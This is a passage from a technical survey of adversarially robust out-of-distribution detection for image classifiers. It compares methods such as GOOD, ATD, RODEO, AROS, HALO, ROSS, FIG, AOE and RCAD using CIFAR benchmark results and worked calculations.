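| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |

Training on perturbed images of known classes and training on perturbed outliers each help with the other's task. ACET perturbs only outliers, yet its network withstood half of the attacks on known classes. RATIO, which does both kinds of training, had a higher robust accuracy than adversarial training with the same perturbation limit. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed outliers teaches the network to ignore meaningless patterns everywhere, and that the extra images reduce overfitting. The benefit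 was smaller for house numbers, where robust accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.8%. They suspect that the outliers, which were web photographs, have too little in common with house numbers.

RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. When Augustin and colleagues trained ACET with the larger network they used for the other methods, the attack used during training seemed to stop working at some point, and the resulting network was not robust. The same happened on CIFAR-100 even with the smaller network. Evidently, a network can lower the loss by making the attack fail, without lowering its confidence everywhere around the outliers.

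### A bound in place of an attack

One way to rule out such failures is to calculate a limit that confidence cannot exceed, instead of searching for the highest confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein did this in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), uses interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each pixel of an outlier image with the whole range of values that an attacker could give it.
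2. For each unit in the first layer, calculate the lowest and highest output that these ranges allow.
3. Repeat this layer by layer up to the logits.
4. From the ranges of the differences between logits, calculate the highest confidence that any class could reach.

For example, let two pixels x₁ and x₂ each vary between 0.4 and 0.6. One ReLU unit outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Each output can range from 0 to 0.2. If the logit lead of class 1 is ten times their sum, the calculated maximum is 4, which means 98% confidence. But the two units are never positive together, so the lead cannot exceed 2, or 88% confidence. The bound is valid but too high, and in a deep network the overestimate grows from layer to layer.

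GOOD therefore trains the network to lower the bound itself, which also favours weights that make the bound tighter. Some training outliers look much like a known class, and forcing a low bound around all of them would hurt the classifier. GOOD can instead lower the bound for only a chosen share of the outliers in each batch, those where this is easiest, and reduce ordinary confidence on the rest.

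The guarantee covers outlier attacks but not inlier attacks. It also holds only for images whose bound someone has calculated, so training does not guarantee a low bound around new outliers. In the same experiments, ACET worked much better starting from real web images than from noise. This fits its original results, where noise had hardly helped with photographs. Both ALOE and RATIO start from real images.

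### Attacks of up to 8/255

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested the existing defences against larger changes, of up to 8/255. They chose this limit because it is common for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and, in their judgement, does not alter what an image shows. They trained every defence with that limit and then used PGD to attack the detection score directly.

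The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over eight sets of outliers. The score is confidence unless the method's name includes a different one. ATOM uses an extra class and perturbs only outliers. OSAD perturbs only images from known classes and adds layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. The last row is the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method.

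| Method | Unaltered | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, no defence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| OSAD | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ATOM (extra class) | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD (discriminator) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

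Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that every earlier defence they tested did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, whichever detection score they used. The best AUROC was 0.415 on CIFAR-10 and 0.363 on CIFAR-100. Some defences stayed above 0.5 when only one of the two sets was attacked.

Earlier tests had missed this partly because they evaluated the detector using attacks on the classifier, as the original tests of OSAD did. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that attack on familiar images, OSAD's AUROC was 0.813. An attack of the same size on the detection score reduced it to 0.544.

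The comparison is harsher on ALOE than the original test, both in attack size and in the outliers used for training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it with photographs of food, a much narrower set than 80 million web images, and its AUROC on unaltered images was only 0.843. They gave ATD the same photographs, so the comparison between the methods is fair in that respect.

A limit of 8/255 may also not always be fair. Augustin and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks began to add features of the target class, such as pointed ears or wheels, at a Euclidean length of 1. They question whether anyone should demand robustness beyond that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so an attack of this size could sometimes give an outlier real features of a known class. Such features seem unlikely to explain results as low as 0.002,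 since attacks on undefended networks produce noise rather than recognisable features.

### A discriminator that learns from a generator

ATD separates detection from classification. A classifier that has already undergone adversarial training turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. A small discriminator D then estimates the probability that the features come from a familiar image. Its training maximises the average of

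log D(F(x + δ)) + α · log(1 − D(F(x′ + δ))) + (1 − α) · log(1 − D(G(z))).

F is the feature extractor, x is a training image, x′ is a real outlier, and G(z) is the features that a generator makes from random numbers. PGD finds the changes δ that minimize each of the first two terms, and α is 0.5. The generator is trained against the discriminator to make D(G(z)) large. It produces features instead of images because features have far fewer dimensions than images, so it should be able to cover a wider range of outliers.

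PGD alters the real images but not the generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, so its output is adversarial without a further search. The second comes from an experiment with points in a plane, where training on perturbed real outliers moved the boundary closer to the familiar points and made outlier detection somewhat more robust, but perturbing the generated points had no such effect. This is probably because the generated points change every round, which leaves the discriminator without a stable target.

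There is less evidence from images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a version of ATD that generates whole images, with and without perturbing those images. When both in-distribution and outlier test images were attacked, its AUROC was 0.560 without the perturbation and 0.546 with it. That difference is small, and the first argument assumes a generator that keeps up with the discriminator and covers many kinds of outlier. Lee's generator had failed to do this even in two dimensions.

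ATD's robust feature extractor matters much more than training its discriminator on perturbations. Replacing the extractor with an ordinary one reduced AUROC under attack from 0.693 to 0.029. Keeping the robust extractor but training the discriminator without perturbations reduced it to 0.511. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.877 on unaltered images and 0.553 under attack.

### Choosing outliers near the data

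Choosing the right outliers may be more useful than covering a broad range of them. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) trained ALOE and ATD with different sets of outliers, changing nothing else. When they replaced Tiny ImageNet photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, both methods became clearly worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

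They support the result with a theorem about two bell curves. In one dimension, let familiar inputs centre on 0 and test outliers on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let an attacker move any input by 0.5. A detector that has learned from outliers centred on a′ puts its boundary halfway, at a′/2. The error rates follow from the normal distribution:

| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Familiar inputs rejected | Test outliers accepted |
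|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | under 0.1% | 93.3% |

If the training outliers are far from the familiar inputs, the detector accepts everything in the wide gap between them. A second theorem shows that nearby outliers aren't enough if they all lie on one side. If they are all to the right of the familiar inputs, for example, the detector also accepts everything to the left. The training outliers should therefore surround the data, as Lee and colleagues wanted their generator's samples to do in 2017.

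RODEO uses much more capable generators, which learned from large collections of images and text:

1. For each class name, find words with a related meaning, such as "nail" for "screw", and drop those that are too similar. Add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a training image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, then turns it into a clean picture again. At each step, a network called CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, steers the result towards one of the new words.
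3. Discard pictures that CLIP still matches too closely to the original class.
4. Put the remaining pictures in an extra class and apply standard adversarial training to all classes, including the new one.

The amount of noise in the second step varies at random, so some images stay close to the original and others move far from it. At test time, the logit of the extra class is the detection score.

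How much RODEO's pictures help depends on what other outliers are available. Mirzaei and colleagues compared sources of outliers in tests where the detector treats one class as familiar and must reject the others. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC under attack was 0.693 with ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.702 with RODEO's pictures. Replacing ImageNet photographs with RODEO's pictures raised it from 0.428 to 0.946 on handwritten digits and from 0.013 to 0.686 on head scans. ImageNet photographs are similar to CIFAR-10 images but have little in common with digits or scans.

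Results were similar in the usual test, which treats all classes of a dataset as familiar. Averaged over several sets of outliers, RODEO and ATD were almost equal on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.932 and 0.943 on unaltered images and 0.695 and 0.691 when both familiar images and outliers were attacked. On CIFAR-100, RODEO reached 0.881 on unaltered images and 0.647 under attack, compared with 0.877 and 0.548 for ATD. RODEO also requires class names that CLIP and the diffusion model understand. On MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with small defects, its AUROC under attack was only 0.149.

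### Outliers in feature space and a stabilising layer

Generating realistic images takes a lot of computation, and a detector may not need them. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which uses no outlier images. AROS first adversarially trains a classifier on the known classes and keeps all but the last layer as a feature extractor. It then fits a bell curve to each class's features and samples artificial outliers from the curve's tails. A two-class detector learns to separate these outliers from real features.

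AROS differs from ATD in the layer in front of that detector, which is a neural ordinary differential equation. This layer lets the features z change for some time according to a learned rule, dz/dt = h(z), instead of calculating an output in one step. Points where h(z) = 0 are equilibria, so features at those points do not change. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if states that start close to it stay close and eventually return to it.

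AROS adds terms to its loss that favor rules such as dz/dt = −(z − 3), which has a stable equilibrium at 3. If an attack moves the starting point from 3 to 3.5, the distance from 3 shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. After five units, z is about 3.003, so the attack barely changes the input to the detector after this layer. The final layer of AROS keeps the equilibria of familiar and artificial foreign features far apart.

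This kind of stability is local, so it helps only if the attack leaves the features close enough to the original equilibrium. The theory does not establish how far a change of 8/255 in the pixels moves the features. The loss encourages the stability conditions but cannot guarantee them for every new image.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AROS had an AUROC of 0.882 on unaltered images and 0.801 when PGD perturbed images from both sets by up to 8/255. In the same test, RODEO fell from 0.756 to 0.378, ATD from 0.820 to 0.371 and ALOE from 0.788 to 0.161. ATD and RODEO scored much lower here than in their own papers, which averaged over outlier sets that differ greatly from CIFAR-10, such as handwritten digits.

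Mirzaei and Mathis also changed one component of AROS at a time:

| Version of AROS | Unaltered | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Without the artificial outliers | 0.853 | 0.765 |
| Without the separating final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 |
| Feature extractor without adversarial training | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Ordinary loss without the stability terms | 0.814 | 0.176 |

Most of AROS's robustness comes from its stability terms. The artificial outliers add less than four points, so AROS is weak evidence that outliers sampled in feature space work better than real or generated images.

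A loss of only eight points under attack is unusually small. The other three detectors lost at least 38 points, and the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost more than 40 points of accuracy under changes of the same size. A layer that pulls nearby inputs together also shrinks the gradients that an attacker follows. Smaller gradients alone would not stop PGD, which uses only their signs, but gradients that round to zero would. Mirzaei and Mathis used 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and they also tried AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. AutoAttack reduced the AUROC only to 0.789, and an adaptive variant reduced it to 0.764. These checks make it less likely that the attacks simply failed to find damaging changes, but a test by another group, using an attack designed for the stabilising layer, would be more convincing.

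Some of the paper's comparison figures also look like copying errors. For two sets of outliers, it lists the same results for ALOE whether the familiar set is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and likewise for ATD. This does not affect the figures for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### One loss for classification and detection

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) returns to a single network that both classifies and detects, as in ALOE. ALOE trains the network to give a perturbed image the target label, whereas HALO trains it to give the unaltered image the target label and to produce a similar output for the perturbed image. HALO takes this separation of the two goals from TRADES, an established method for training robust classifiers.

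For a training image x with class y, the loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + γ · L(θ, x + 2δ, ỹ).

For an outlier x′, it is

KL(p(x′) ‖ U) + β · max KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ)).

HALO minimizes the average of the first loss plus a constant η times the average of the second. The constant β weights stability under attack relative to correct output on unaltered images. The main experiments use β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2.

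The term with γ is meant to preserve accuracy. Adversarial training tends to push the decision boundary further from the training images than necessary. HALO therefore doubles the change δ that the attack found and labels the resulting image ỹ, the class an ordinary network predicts for x + δ. This encourages the robust network to change its prediction beyond the limit, where its output need not stay constant.

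Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example with two known classes and two groups of outliers to illustrate why training should include attacks on both inliers and outliers. A network trained only on perturbed inliers resisted attacks on inliers but not on outliers, and one trained only on perturbed outliers had the opposite weakness. Only training on both produced boundaries that withstood every allowed perturbation.

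In their image experiments, TRADES, which uses no outliers, did better than ALOE on five of six outlier sets, even when the attack altered only the outliers. Training on perturbed outliers is therefore not a substitute for a good method of training on the known classes. HALO combines both and beat TRADES on all six sets.

The table compares these results with those of Mirzaei and Mathis for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with images from both datasets perturbed by up to 8/255. The two papers differ in training details, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 attack steps, while Mirzaei and Mathis used 1,000.

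| Method | Mirzaei and Mathis, unaltered | Mirzaei and Mathis, attacked | Lyons Keenan and colleagues, unaltered | Lyons Keenan and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.738 | 0.319 |
| TRADES | – | – | 0.717 | 0.445 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.801 | 0.350 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | – | – |
| HALO | – | – | 0.834 | 0.489 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | – | – |

The two papers report fairly similar results for ATD but not for ALOE, so small differences between methods in separate papers mean little. The gap between HALO and AROS is far too large to explain this way, but neither paper tested both methods under the same attack.

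HALO is still slightly below chance on this pair, where the outliers look most like the familiar images. Across all six sets, its AUROC under attack averages 0.618, compared with 0.489 for ATD. ATD's average depends heavily on handwritten digits, where it scores 0.955 and HALO scores 0.771. Without the digits, the averages are 0.588 for HALO and 0.396 for ATD.

### Smoothing the score instead of retraining

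All these methods require a new round of adversarial training. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) leave the network unchanged and modify only the score calculation. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of each test image, adds different random noise to each, computes an ordinary detection score for every copy, and uses the median as the final score. A few extreme scores have little effect on the median, so an attacker has to shift about half of them to change it much.

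ROSS also uses the spread of the scores, because they tend to vary more for outliers. It measures the spread by the median absolute deviation, s, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from their own median, m. High scores mean familiar. With a threshold t that 95% of familiar images exceed, the final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/s).

With t = 0.6 and λ = 0.05 (the value in the main experiments), an image with a median of 0.9 and a spread of 0.02 gets 0.6 + 0.3 · 3.5 = 1.65. An image with the same median and a spread of 0.2 gets 0.6 + 0.3 · 1.25 = 0.975. Images below the threshold get no bonus for stability, because some outliers have low but very steady scores.

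The amount of noise matters most. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outliers, with attacks of up to 8/255 on either the CIFAR-10 images or the outliers, but not both.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
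| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

With the strongest noise, the detector barely works even without an attack, so attacks make little difference. Its score approaches a constant, which has an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack. The main experiments use noise of 0.1. At that level, ROSS with the best of four underlying scores reached an AUROC of 0.591 against inlier attacks and 0.588 against outlier attacks, compared with 0.355 and 0.179 for the same score without smoothing. On CIFAR-100, ROSS remained below chance against both.

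HALO's tests used the same familiar set, six sets of outliers, type of network and attack limit. Its AUROC averaged 0.778 against inlier attacks and 0.796 against outlier attacks, almost 20 points above ROSS. It also scored higher on unaltered images, at 0.911 compared with 0.866. The attacks differed in detail, but adversarial training appears to work much better than smoothing.

ROSS's figures may also be too high, because the main attack follows the gradient of the unsmoothed score. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice with a test at 4/255, in which an attack that averaged gradients over noisy copies was about three AUROC points weaker. That test used five copies instead of 25, and they do not report the same check at 8/255. They concede that networks with adversarial training, such as ALOE, may resist stronger attacks better, and they recommend ROSS as a first line of defence for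 networks that cannot be retrained. Processing the copies together made each prediction only about 1.2 times slower.

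## 2021–2025: finding training outliers with the classifier's own energy function

ALOE, RATIO and ACET search for outliers to which the classifier assigns a high class probability. A search can also use energy, a single number that summarises the size of the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. Following the gradient of the energy leads to inputs that the classifier treats as similar to its training data.

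### From logits to energy

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all class probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits plays no part in classification. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this spare level to describe how common an input is:

1. Treat the exponential of each logit as proportional to the joint probability of the input x and class k, so that p(x, k) = exp(zₖ)/Z. The constant Z makes the total over all inputs and classes equal to one.
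2. Add up the classes to get the probability of the input itself, p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))/Z.
3. Take the negative logarithm and leave out Z, which is the same for every input. The result is the energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) gives the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Inputs with lower energy have higher probability density under the model. Nobody can calculate Z for images, but a detector only has to rank inputs, and the ranking doesn't depend on Z.

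Two inputs with the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both get a confidence of 88%, because the first class leads by 2 in each case. Their energies are −2.13 and −12.13. A detector based on confidence can't separate them, while one based on energy scores the second as far more familiar.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number, but whose energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a larger top logit, so these differences partly cancel in the sum.

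Using energy instead of confidence on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network cut the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on texture images it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so it doesn't determine the energy. In the one-feature model, the logits (2x, 0) and (x, −x) give exactly the same probabilities but different energies:

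| Input | Class-1 probability | Energy with logits (2x, 0) | Energy with logits (x, −x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 (class 2) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −2.02 |
| x = 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| x = 1 (class 1) | 0.88 | −2.13 | −1.13 |
| x = 5 (unknown class) | over 0.9999 | −10.00 | −5.00 |

The first version gives members of class 2 the highest energy in the table, which marks them as the most foreign points, while the second gives them lower energy than class 1. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. This happens in the second version, but nothing in the loss enforces it. Far from the data, energy has the same weakness as confidence. The logits keep growing with distance, so both versions give their lowest energy to the unknown class at x = 5.

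Grathwohl and colleagues trained the energy directly. They lowered it at real images and raised it at artificial images, which they found by starting from noise and moving towards lower energy. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the same network with ordinary training. But its energy separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.67, while an ordinary network's confidence reached 0.85. Training also diverged regularly, and they had to restart it with other settings.

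Their method did change the results of searches that started from noise. They altered noise images until a network was more than 90% confident that each showed a car. The ordinary network reached that confidence on shapeless noise, whereas the images made for the energy-trained network began to show parts of cars.

### Two directions from the same input

The gradient of the energy on the input is

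∇E(x) = −(p₁∇z₁ + … + p_K∇z_K).

A small step against this gradient raises a weighted sum of the logits, with the largest weight on the class already predicted as most likely. If the starting image belongs to no known class, the altered image usually doesn't either, but its energy is now lower, which wrongly marks it as more familiar. Training on such images can correct this error.

Back-propagating the cross-entropy gives a different direction. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, write this loss as

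L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x), where E(x, y) = −z_y.

An attack that raises the loss therefore lowers both the logit of the labelled class and the energy of the input. In experiments on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, PGD produced images with much lower energy than the originals, and more steps lowered the energy further. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class raised the energy, because they lower the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

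The two directions can be opposite at the start. From x = 1 in the one-feature model, raising the cross-entropy for class 1 means moving left, towards the decision boundary, while lowering the energy means moving right, towards the unknown class at x = 5. The energy search is meant to find inputs that the classifier wrongly treats as familiar, rather than inputs that it assigns to the wrong class. It also needs no label, so it can be used on outliers, which have no correct class.

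### Sampling outliers from a trained classifier

In *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021) drew outliers from a trained classifier and fine-tuned it on them. They call the method FIG, for fine-tuning discriminators by implicit generators. The generator is "implicit" because it is a formula applied to the classifier's logits and has no weights of its own.

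They wanted images whose class probabilities have low entropy. Through a series of inequalities they replaced the entropy with another function, which they also call an energy:

F(x) = z₁(1 − exp(z₁)) + … + z_K(1 − exp(z_K)), after dividing all logits by 5.

The sampling then works as follows:

1. Start with random pixels, drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1.
2. Move every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that lowers F, add random noise, and clip the result to the valid range.
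3. Repeat until the classifier's confidence stops changing, usually after 10 to 100 steps.

This is a version of Langevin dynamics, which draws samples from a probability distribution by combining gradient steps with noise. The theory requires the full gradient and endless small steps. FIG uses only the gradient's signs and stops early, so it is closer to a noisy version of PGD. It resembles ACET's search from noise, but ACET keeps each pixel within 0.3 of its starting value, while FIG can move pixels anywhere in the valid range.

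The derivation of F is flawed because one of its inequalities requires the logarithm of the summed exponentials to be at least as large as the sum of the logits. This fails for two logits of 10, where the first is 10.7 and the second is 20. As a result, F doesn't always favour confident outputs. F is −12.8 for the logits (10, 0), where confidence is nearly 100%, and −25.6 for (10, 10), where confidence is 50%. In practice, F is by far most sensitive to the largest logit, and the samples did get a confidence close to 1 at the start of fine-tuning.

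### Fine-tuning and results

In each round, Zhao and colleagues draw a batch of real images and a tenth as many samples from the current classifier. They update the classifier's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the real images and raise the entropy of its predictions on the samples. Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability, so this has the same goal as training with uniform targets.

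However, the entropy term pushes towards that goal more weakly than the uniform-target loss does. At x = −2 in the one-feature model, its derivative is only 0.07, compared with 0.48 for the uniform-target loss, and it shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%. On CIFAR-10, the entropy term still lowered confidence in newly drawn samples from nearly 1 to about 0.1, although the same sampler generated the samples for both training and testing.

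The table gives AUROC averaged over four types of network, with confidence as the score. The outliers are photographs from four collections, each in a resized and a cropped version.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.790 |
| High entropy on Gaussian noise | 0.967 | 0.884 | 0.785 |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 0.944 | 0.850 | 0.768 |
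| Lee's generator | 0.946 | 0.892 | 0.798 |
| FIG | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.866 |

The comparison with Gaussian noise is the most informative because only the samples differ. Noise did not help on the two sets of photographs, so FIG's gain there comes from the gradient search. ACET's search from noise had hardly improved detection of such photographs. FIG's longer search may explain the difference, but FIG also started from a trained network, and using it from the beginning of training worked less well.

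Adversarial training with cross-entropy did worse than ordinary training on both photograph sets. It starts from training images, changes each pixel by 0.1 and keeps the original label, so it rewards confidence where FIG penalises it. The result therefore doesn't show that the cross-entropy gradient is worse at finding outliers. A fair test would give both kinds of sample the same label.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only through its harmonic mean with AUROC. Their values are about half of what the usual formula gives, apparently because they left out a factor of 2. If the figures refer to the ResNet18 network, one can work backwards to the accuracy:

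| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 95% | about 77% |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | about 89% | about 64% |
| FIG | about 95% | about 76% |

FIG thus seems to cost little accuracy, and certainly much less than adversarial training.

Detection worked best when the samples came from the classifier being trained. It was worse when Zhao and colleagues drew them from a fixed copy of the original network, and generally worse still the more the sampler's architecture differed from the classifier's. Using more than one sample for every ten real images also reduced the benefit. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some samples belong to known classes, so training on a larger share of samples makes the classifier less confident on real images.

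### One energy step from a generated image

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) replaced the long search from noise with a single step from a generated image. Its method, AOE, uses the log-sum-exp energy of Grathwohl and colleagues.

The starting images come from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the known classes. Botschen and colleagues raised the variance of its random inputs to 2, which makes the pictures less realistic, and generated about 10,000 of them. During fine-tuning, AOE changes each picture x to

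x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇E(x)).

This is FGSM with energy in place of the loss and a minus sign so that the step lowers the energy. The classifier then trains on x̂ with a uniform target, alongside the ordinary training images. The main experiments use ε = 0.5 and ten passes through the data. Even a step of 0.1 brought the energies of the generated images much closer to those of real CIFAR-100 images, although the generated images still didn't look like real ones.

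The energy step is fairly similar to earlier searches. ALOE raises the uniform-target loss, whose gradient weights each ∇zₖ by pₖ − 1/K, while the energy step weights it by pₖ. With ten classes and 99% confidence, the favoured class has a weight of 0.89 in ALOE and 0.99 in the energy step. The main difference is that when all probabilities are equal, the uniform-target loss has no slope, but the energy can still have one.

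The uniform target also does not guarantee a high energy. If all ten logits equal 10, the softmax output is exactly uniform, but the energy is −12.3, lower than that of the CIFAR-10 image in Liu's example. Liu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by penalising outliers directly when their energy falls below a chosen limit. The mismatch seems to do little harm to AOE, since detection by energy improved more than detection by confidence.

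### Step size, random noise and accuracy

The table compares AOE with outlier exposure on the same generated pictures, unaltered or with random noise added. AUROC is an average over eight outlier sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.869 | 94.6% | 0.792 | 0.818 | 75.5% |
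| Outlier exposure | 0.944 | 0.938 | 94.5% | 0.817 | 0.844 | 75.5% |
| Outlier exposure with noise | 0.947 | 0.966 | 94.5% | 0.845 | 0.911 | 75.0% |
| AOE | 0.951 | 0.968 | 94.4% | 0.861 | 0.937 | 74.8% |

A step size of 0 is plain outlier exposure. As Botschen and colleagues increased the step towards 1, detection improved, levelled off and then declined slightly on both datasets. At a step size of 0.5, the AUROC with energy was 3.0 points higher than at 0 on CIFAR-10 and 9.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell slowly over the whole range, by at most 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100.

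Random noise accounts for most of the improvement. With energy as the score, it gave 2.8 of the 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 points on CIFAR-100. The remaining 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 are too few to show that the gradient helps, especially as the reported error bars reflect differences between outlier sets, not between training runs. The remaining 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence that it does.

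The choice of test sets may also favour both altered versions. Two of the eight consist of plain noise, and a third consists of the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. None pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where noise-based training had helped least.

Botschen and colleagues leave real outliers to future work, but a method closely related to AOE had already used them. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from Tiny ImageNet photographs, left some unaltered and changed the rest with several gradient-sign steps. These steps could target confidence, energy or another detection score.

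| Familiar set | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, Zhu's method | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, Zhu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 11.7% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 60.1% | 75.9% | 75.7% |

These gains are consistent but small. AUROC rose by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.0 and 9.3 points for AOE. Gradient steps may help most when the starting outliers are poor, although the two studies used different test sets. Zhu and colleagues also found that very large steps removed the gain, and that altering every outlier could make detection worse than altering none.

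### A one-step test of robustness

Botschen and colleagues also attacked the test outliers with FGSM. The energy detector's AUROC fell more slowly after AOE than after plain outlier exposure. After AOE, it stayed above chance at every step size up to 1, whereas after plain outlier exposure it dropped below chance on some outlier sets once the step size exceeded 0.75.

This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack takes a single step, much like the one used in training. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) describe how classifiers trained on one-step attacks can fail against attacks with more steps. At some point in training, the error against PGD jumps, and the energy difference between original and attacked images grows sharply at the same time. They trained their networks on perturbed images of known classes, so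 the same failure may not occur with AOE, but if it did, an FGSM test could easily miss it.

The attack also raises the uniform-target loss, although the detector being tested uses energy. PGD attacks aimed directly at the detection score had already pushed earlier defences below chance. Training on generated outliers alone does not protect against these attacks. Without adversarial training, the detector of Mirzaei and colleagues had an AUROC of 0 under 1,000-step PGD. AOE has not yet been tested against a comparable attack.

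Botschen and colleagues tried PGD during training, but one-step training gave consistently better detection. They also tried perturbing the in-distribution images to raise their energy, while still training the classifier to treat them as familiar. This made the results significantly worse, so AOE perturbs only outliers and, unlike ALOE and HALO, does not train against attacks on in-distribution images.

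## 2022: raising uncertainty after one large gradient step (RCAD)

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) introduced RCAD (reducing confidence along adversarial directions) in *Adversarial Unlearning*. Like the later AOE, it takes one long gradient step and trains the classifier to give an uncertain output at the resulting point. RCAD aims to raise accuracy, while AOE gives up a little accuracy for better detection.

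RCAD is a regularisation method, meaning a change to training that reduces overfitting. A network overfits when it learns features that correlate with the correct labels in its training examples only by chance. For instance, if several frog photos in a small training set happen to share a pattern of camera noise, the network may treat that pattern as a sign of a frog. RCAD should make the network drop such features, which is the "unlearning" in the paper's title.

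### The method line by line

The whole method fits into a function of five lines. For a training image x with class y, it works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss L(θ, x, y).
2. Back-propagate the loss to the pixels and take one step in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + α · ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)

3. Run the classifier on x̃ and compute the entropy of its output, H(x̃) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).
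4. Return the combined loss, L(θ, x, y) − λ · H(x̃), which training then minimises.

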